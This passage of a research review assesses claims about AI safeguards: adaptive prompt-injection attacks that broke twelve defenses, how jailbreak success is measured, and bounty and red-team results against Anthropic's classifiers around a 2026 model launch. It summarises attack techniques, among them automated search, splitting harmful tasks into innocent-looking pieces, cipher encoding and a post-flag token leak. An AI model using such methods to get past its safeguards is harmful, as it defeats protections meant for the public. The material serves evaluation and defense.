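- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that an automated search found to discourage harmful answers.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers.
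- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Developers had mostly tested such defenses on fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and used plenty of computing power. In their search attack, one language model proposes wordings, another scores how close each comes to working, and the best ones feed into the next round. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wordings that worked.

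The trained attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. The table gives results for seven of the other defenses on two of the models tested. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
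|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the search attack succeeded against the undefended model three times out of four. A developer who tested a new defense on that model with the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate and might have credited the defense.

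Each figure comes from about 80 test cases, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini is too large to be noise, but on Gemini the same defense made almost no difference. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Keeping a defense secret gave only limited protection. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

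Researchers had earlier defeated 30 of 32 image defenses by hand in three bulk re-tests. Applying that rate here would have given each of the twelve defenses a 94% chance of failing. If failing means that attacks succeed more than half the time, all twelve failed and the forecast's Brier score is about 0.004. If failing requires a success rate of about 90%, PIGuard survived and Data Sentinel arguably did too, since the attacker made the model do the wrong task with just over 80% accuracy. Counting both as survivors raises the Brier score to 0.15.

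That rate would be a poor guide to "plan-then-execute" defenses, which Nasr and colleagues left out because the attack was bound to fail in most of the test cases. These systems make the agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so planted commands cannot change the plan. They suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next.

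### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense on which the search attack was also tested. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each case, while the automated search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, but the contestants as a group did better than either.

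Most individual submissions failed. When MELON protected GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, about 1% of submissions got through.

### Defenses for agents, and attackers who learn

Some of these results were foreseeable from a paper published seven months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built their own versions of eight defenses and tested them on agents based on two small open models, Vicuna and Llama 3. With no defense, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama 3. Fine-tuning the model to ignore injections, one of the eight defenses, reduced the rate on Vicuna to 12%. After the researchers adapted the attacks to the defenses, the attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both models.

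A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 3. The October study included Protect AI's detector and Prompt Sandwiching, both among the eight defenses in the March paper, so readers of that paper already had direct evidence about two of the twelve defenses. That evidence was limited because Zhan and colleagues used the models' weights to build their attacks and ran only 100 test cases. Comparing the adapted attacks with the 56% and 9% is also unfair, because those figures came from unoptimised attacks.

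A newer benchmark, described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), measures how much an attacker gains by learning from failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked each other and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how earlier attempts had gone, while the defender started afresh each time.

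| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone could explain much of this, because fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. To separate learning from luck, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts with no memory of the earlier ones. In three scenarios, the attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without won none. In a separate test, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%.

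The success rates were still rising when the rounds ran out, so they don't measure how often a patient attacker would succeed. In the October study, half of the successful searches against undefended GPT-5 Mini took more than 58 queries, so a 15-query limit would have missed them.

Average rates also hid large differences between tasks. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more contests. In one, attackers extracted a protected secret from Opus in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini in 3 of 60. In the other, they used forged reviewers' scores for a paper to fool Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. Forecasts for these two scenarios based on each model's average would have been badly wrong for both models.

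### Attacks that worked mainly on paper

People who publish attacks have also overstated their results. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example was a cut-off answer that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. They read complete answers and found them mostly vague or incoherent.

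Many researchers had counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse, even if its answer was useless. Souly and colleagues proposed a stricter score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. A judge, usually another language model, rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is neither specific nor convincing scores zero, the same as a refusal.

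They compared this method and seven others with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so using it to choose the most dangerous attack would have been worse than picking at random. StrongREJECT and HarmBench, a classifier released at about the same time, were within about 0.02 of the human average.

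Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, and most of the jailbreaks got low scores. But an attacker who used the best jailbreak for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on every model. So a forecaster could correctly doubt most of the published attacks and still be wrong to think the models were safe.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the labels of four automated judges with human labels on the outputs of five attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Agreement between judges was little help in identifying correct labels, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

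The researchers correct an attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful:

corrected rate = reported rate × precision

Suppose a judge counts attack A as successful on 90 of 100 requests and attack B on 60. People then check a sample of the flagged answers and find that 30% of A's are harmful and 80% of B's. With these invented figures, the corrected rates are:

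- attack A: 0.90 × 0.30 = 27%
- attack B: 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

Best-of-N is an attack that makes many slightly altered attempts at the same request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards.

Best-of-N's measured success rate is especially prone to inflation by judges that wrongly flag harmless answers, because the attack can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and evaluators usually count one flagged answer as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that never works will still get about ten flagged answers in 10,000 attempts, and its reported success rate will be close to 100%.

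One remedy is to collect several flagged answers for each request. At a precision of 30%, a single flagged answer is probably harmless, but the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This assumes the judge's errors are independent, which they may not be if something about the request leads the judge to make the same mistake repeatedly.

The correction can also make an attack's success rate too low, because it ignores harmful answers that the judge missed. If 10% of the requests marked as failures were actually successes, attack A's rate would rise from 27% to 28% and attack B's from 48% to 52%. The researchers could not measure such misses well because they had people label only answers that another judge had already flagged. This also excluded obvious refusals, so the judges' near-chance accuracy applies only to difficult cases.

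Most re-tests of defenses are much less exposed to this problem. In prompt injection, a program can check whether the agent sent the email or changed the file. Nasr and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier's score to guide their attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers. This could have produced attacks that fooled the classifier, but they checked the successful attacks by hand.

Even with a perfect judge, small samples and minor technical choices make measured success rates imprecise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. They also ran one suffix attack on a small Llama model with slightly different settings, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate varied from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message,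 the standing instructions that come before the user's request. A forecast of 80% could therefore look accurate or nearly ten points too high, depending on details that many papers don't report.

### Whether the answers are any use

The human labelers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would have failed. So even a corrected success rate can exaggerate the danger. *The Jailbreak Tax* measures the loss of quality directly:

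jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy before anyone trained or instructed it to refuse the questions, and J is its accuracy after a jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, had a tax of 91%, so about 8% of the model's answers were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning reduced its accuracy very little.

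Across attacks, a jailbreak's success rate had no clear link to how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. In 2025, someone might reasonably have concluded that poor answers would keep limiting the harm from many jailbreaks as models improved.

About a year later, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude models, where the strongest lost far less of their ability than the weakest. The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of their 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a code or cipher, and the stronger models could decode some ciphers that the weaker ones could not. The Llama study included translation into other languages but no ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

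The type of task still made a difference. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 12.0% on a test that mostly required recalling facts and by 21.8% on the one that required the most reasoning. But averages over jailbreaks understate how much performance an attacker can preserve by choosing a good one. An automated attack designed to evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

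The early claims about attacks counted empty answers as successes, a measurement error that better grading can reduce. The loss of ability was real, but it was specific to the models and attacks of the time. A forecaster who treated it as permanent would have underestimated the harm that later jailbreaks could do.

### Whether language models are harder to test

In February 2025, before most of these re-tests, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models are harder to study than attacks on image classifiers. The standard image problem sets a fixed limit on how much an attacker can change the image and has a clear measure of success, and gradients lead to strong attacks. With language models, a jailbreaker can write anything, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and gradients are less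 useful because text consists of separate words. Developers also change closed models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

They warned that another decade of research might bring no meaningful progress. It is too early to judge that warning, but the later results are relevant to several of their arguments. The tests are not fully independent, because Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the October 2025 re-test.

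The argument about measurement has held up well for jailbreaks, as the problems with automated judges show. It applies less to prompt injection, because the attacker's goal is often a specific action. Rando and colleagues accept this but point out that a realistic test then needs a convincing simulation of the agent's environment, which takes a lot of resources to build.

They also wrote that the best attacks often come from human experts and that optimisation cannot find them. Results eight months later only partly supported this. The contestants together beat the search attack, but it matched or beat most of the individual contestants who could be compared with it, and automated attacks were enough to break nearly all of the twelve defenses.

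Rando and colleagues saw little hope of building defenses on firm principles, because no one can list all the attacks that a defense must withstand. Plan-then-execute systems are a partial exception, because they protect an agent's choice of actions without having to recognise an attack. As with certified image classifiers, however, the guarantee covers only part of what users need.

Some researchers object that newer models are plainly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks but not of the worst ones. GPT-5 Mini fits that description, since the fixed attack never worked on it but the search attack usually did. However, the search succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without a defense. GPT-5 Mini may have been more robust, or the search may just have been too short. Nasr and colleagues believed a longer search would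 have raised the success rate, but they did not test this.

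## Safeguards on deployed models, 2025 and 2026

Companies also make claims about the safeguards on models that the public uses. Since January 2025, Anthropic has made several claims specific enough to compare with what attackers then achieved. The record is therefore mostly about Anthropic, and much of it comes from the company's own reports.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic builds classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks. Developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers of each kind, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and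 known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, they change the list and generate new examples.

The system has both an input and an output classifier. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimises

λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets how much it counts. Because the sum includes every token, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

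An attacker could try to hide a harmful answer from the output classifier by having the model encode it, so the developers trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code. On a sample of red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### The bounty and the public demonstration

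Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by an early version of these classifiers. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and a survey that the participants spent 4,720 hours on their attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

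The finding of no universal jailbreaks depended partly on the threshold. FAR.AI later required success more than 75% of the time, and by a similar standard any report that answered eight or nine of the ten questions would have counted as a universal jailbreak. But the half-detail scores probably overstated how well the attacks worked. The best reports mostly exploited the automated grader, either by rewording questions until they seemed innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points because of their length.

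One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this jailbreak, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers. But a real attacker could have used it, so anyone forecasting attacks on a deployed product has to allow for such bugs.

The classifiers in the bounty were also too strict to release, since they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The team then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the new version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It had faced only a fixed set of attacks, without people trying to break it as they had in the bounty.

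In February 2025, Anthropic put a classifier-protected model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This did not contradict the paper on the earlier bounty, in which Sharma and colleagues had written that their participants were only a subset of potential attackers and that new strategies would emerge. But within days it proved wrong anyone who had expected the public to fail because the bounty participants had.

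### What zero successes show

By January 2026, Anthropic had tested a newer version. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one.

A simple calculation shows how much a result like this rules out. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour of red-teaming. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

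P(none) = e^(−rT)

If attackers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours falls to 5% when rT is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate after a test that finds none is therefore 3/T. For 1,700 hours, the bound is 3/1,700, or about one universal jailbreak every 570 hours. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the bound, 100 people working for 100 hours each would find about 18. Those 10,000 hours are not much for a model with millions of users.

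The 4,720 hours of the 2025 bounty give a tighter bound of about 6 universal jailbreaks per 10,000 hours, or between 4 and 9 given the uncertainty about the hours. At that rate, there could be up to three in another 4,720 hours. The universal jailbreak found in the public demonstration was therefore compatible with the bounty's result, even ignoring the differences between the two systems.

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. To calculate a probability from zero successes, a forecaster also needs a view of which rates were plausible before testing. If all rates seemed equally plausible, the chance of at least one universal jailbreak in the next H hours, after T hours without one, would be H/(T + H). After 1,700 hours without one, that is 50% for the next 1,700 hours and 85% for the next 10,000. A forecaster who initially thought low rates more plausible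 would give lower figures.

The calculation also wrongly treats all hours of red-teaming as interchangeable. Active participants in the 2025 bounty averaged about 26 hours each. If an expert needs 200 hours to develop a universal jailbreak, many shorter efforts could fail and still be weak evidence about whether that expert would succeed. Participants who try the same well-known techniques also duplicate each other's work, so much of the 1,700 hours may be redundant.

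Future attackers may also have better skills, tools or incentives than the testers. The 2025 bounty paid for answers with half the normal detail, so participants had little reason to develop a stronger attack once they reached that level. All these problems make the calculated bound too low. The bound may be too high if the developer strengthens the safeguard after the test, and it no longer applies if the definition of a universal jailbreak changes.

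CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a powerful automated attack on closed models in February 2026, and in April found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This does not contradict the bound for Anthropic's safeguards, because GPT-5.5 uses different ones. But it gave forecasters a reason to expect that an expert team might succeed much faster than bounty participants.

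### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. For cybersecurity, a probe checks the model's internal signals in every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a language-model classifier. If the system blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

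In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic forecast that its cybersecurity classifiers would survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", though it did not expect them to be perfectly robust. It based this forecast on several tests, most of which used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
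|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 1,000 hours | two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about five days on each of two approaches | jailbreaks for several tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 20 hours | no jailbreaks |
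| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | a few hours, then about two more days | jailbreak for single questions, then partial success on longer tasks |

By the earlier calculation, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is still consistent with a rate of about 30 per 10,000 hours. The participants also faced restrictions that a real attacker might not: they could not automate their attacks through developer access, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

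Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete each short hacking task, and could split the task into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones against the same attacker, but it doesn't show how well they would work against a better one.

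The UK institute made the most progress. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack as an agent. They could not reliably make it complete long tasks, but they were still improving the method when Anthropic released the model.

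Whether the forecast of "several days" was right depends on what the safeguards had to prevent:

| What the safeguards had to prevent | UK institute's result | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to single questions | jailbreak within a few hours | no |
| Any steps of a longer attack | partial success after about two more days | borderline |
| Complete long attacks, reliably | no success by the launch | yes, for as long as the test lasted |

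Anthropic probably meant universal jailbreaks, which the system card defines as unblocking most or all cybersecurity tasks at once. If so, the UK institute did not refute the forecast. But Anthropic already had the institute's interim results when it published the forecast, so it deserves less credit than for a prediction made before the test. The institute also warned that its time and effort did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. A team that already had suitable methods might be faster.

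On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no testers had yet found a universal jailbreak, which it described as one that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". The UK institute's results are consistent with this claim if a universal jailbreak has to work on long agentic tasks. At launch, Anthropic had explicitly limited its claim about outside testers to such tasks, but the June 12 statement left out that limit. If answers to single questions count, the institute's first jailbreak might have qualified, but the institute's published summary doesn't give the share of questions on which it worked.

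The same statement contains a second forecast, that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. This is a sensible expectation given the history of such safeguards, but without a deadline no one can show it was wrong. It also does little to help someone decide whether a model is safe to release this month.

### The Amazon report and the export-control order

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak soon after Fable 5 launched. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It said Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. Anthropic and someone who had forecast a jailbreak within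 a week could therefore have disagreed about whether the forecast was correct.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS says this was the first time the government had used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

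The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The administration said it had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it narrow and said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of new leading models. CNAS writes that the government issued the order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

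Anthropic later tested whether Fable 5 had given the Amazon researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak was real but added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. However, Anthropic has a strong interest in that conclusion, and its tests cover only the examples in the report, not what else the technique might have unlocked with more work.

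Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases, but that it also blocked more harmless coding requests. That figure is for one known technique, and similar figures for other defenses have repeatedly fallen in re-tests where attackers adapted. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

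The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic. The return does not show who was right about the severity, because by then Anthropic had changed the safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models.

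Anthropic's forecasts had focused on universal jailbreaks, but the shutdown followed a report of a narrow one. Even perfect forecasts of universal jailbreaks would not have predicted the shutdown, because that required forecasting what officials would consider serious, and there was no agreed standard.

### Results since the return

0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, reports in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The shutdown cut short its tests of Fable 5, and 0DIN expected that model's count to rise once access returned. The downward trend agrees with Anthropic's automated tests, but the size of the drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is unreliable.

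Anthropic reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30, and FAR.AI's tests in July did not find one either. In August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Because the safeguards kept changing under the same model name, a June test of the biology safeguards is a poor basis for a forecast about September.

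On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than saying it had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. A universal jailbreak known only to a few confidential testers might not fit that description.

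Outside testers at Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 in about 74 hours. By itself, this is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a rate as high as one every 25 hours. The testers reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that its policy allowed the requests. In ten of the 11 cases, the testers had divided a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. A reviewer more concerned about the combined answers might have counted some of these as successes, although the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

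Anthropic had also changed its policy to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, though the model still blocks searches for them in compiled programs. Much of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June would therefore probably not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1, although the demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability still might.

The September results are a reasonable starting point for a forecast about a later version of Fable, but they cannot show whether its safeguards will be as strong, because both the model and the classifiers may change.

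### Scales for the severity of a jailbreak

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with partner companies. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. CNAS had proposed its own criteria in late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The two proposals overlap but differ in what they measure:

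| Question | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| On how many tasks does it work? | breadth of capability gain | universality |
| What does it let an attacker do? | capability gain over existing tools | unlocks |
| Does it work in single answers, conversations or long agentic tasks? | none | depth |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | ease of weaponization | none |
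| How easily can others get it? | discoverability | diffusion |

Under Anthropic's draft, raters score a jailbreak on each of the four criteria, and the total determines a provisional level. They can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. The jailbreak in the Amazon findings would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of those findings are right. CNAS's paper sets no scores or weights, so applying it would produce a description of the jailbreak instead of a single level.

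CNAS's depth criterion would be especially useful for judging the forecast of "several days". The UK institute's jailbreak worked on single questions within hours and on parts of agentic tasks about two days later. A forecaster could have predicted a date for each level, and each prediction would have been clearly right or wrong. Anthropic's breadth criterion would settle whether a jailbreak that works on many questions is universal, which is another part of the dispute.

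With a scale like Anthropic's, forecasters could replace the prediction that someone will "eventually" find a universal jailbreak with a more specific one, such as "By 1 March 2027, someone outside the company will report a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that rates CJS-3 or higher." They could give this a probability and calculate its Brier score after that date. The forecast would still need to name who does the rating. Anthropic and the US government would probably have rated the Amazon jailbreak differently in June, and because raters are free to raise a level, they could disagree even when they accept the same facts.

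It would also need to fix the date of the rating, because capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. A prediction that a jailbreak would be severe could therefore be correct when the jailbreak was reported but incorrect a year later, even if the model did exactly the same thing.

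Discoverability creates a similar problem. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero on that criterion, and its score rises if the method leaks. The rating then depends partly on whether the method stays secret, which a forecast of a safeguard's strength should leave out. It would be better to forecast breadth and capability gain separately and use the overall level only to decide how urgently to respond.

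## Predictions recorded before the result was known

Anthropic had already seen some of the test results when it published its forecast of "several days". Research on safeguards contains few predictions that people recorded before they could know the outcome, and most of those cover only part of the question.

### The Hypermind forecast for CIFAR-10

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best result that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three benchmarks measured ability in competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and video recognition (Something Something v2). The fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that researchers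 had used to test many defenses.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low | no |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low | yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high | yes |

Robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated the result. The result fell in the lower tail of their distribution but inside the 90% interval, so they were somewhat too optimistic about defenses but not badly overconfident. Carlini remembers overestimating it too, but the Hypermind forecast is better evidence because it was recorded in advance.

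One robustness result is far too little evidence to conclude that people underestimate how fast AI gains abilities and overestimate how fast it becomes safer. An overconfident forecaster whose "90%" intervals contain only half of all results would still have had a 50% chance of being right this time.

The two misses are stronger evidence of overconfidence, though they concern AI abilities rather than attacks on safeguards. If the intervals had been calibrated and the four results independent, two or more results would have fallen outside their intervals about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so their results are not really independent. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, which may have made them look more certain than they were.

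The closing date also mattered a great deal. The 50.3% on MATH came from the language model Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The robustness forecast may also have been wrong mainly about timing. An undated copy of a CIFAR-10 leaderboard on Carlini's website lists two models from 2023 papers with robust accuracies of 70.69% and 71.07%, just above what the forecasters had expected for June 2022.

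The forecasters were not safety researchers, and they had little reason to spend long on the question, since the prize money averaged about $20 per person for each benchmark and year. They were also predicting how much defenders would improve rather than whether an attack on a particular defense would succeed.

Nobody appears to have publicly graded the later robustness forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded the June 2023 forecasts for MATH and MMLU but did not report the result for robust accuracy. The leaderboard copy can't be used to grade that forecast, because a paper's year of publication does not show whether its result was out by 30 June. It can't be used to grade the 2024 and 2025 forecasts either.

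### Experts, generalists and hallway conversations

Steinhardt's 2023 review is more useful for comparing forecasters. By then the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters did worst of the groups he compared, because the MMLU result was again far outside the range they had considered likely. Steinhardt's own forecasts did well, and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better.

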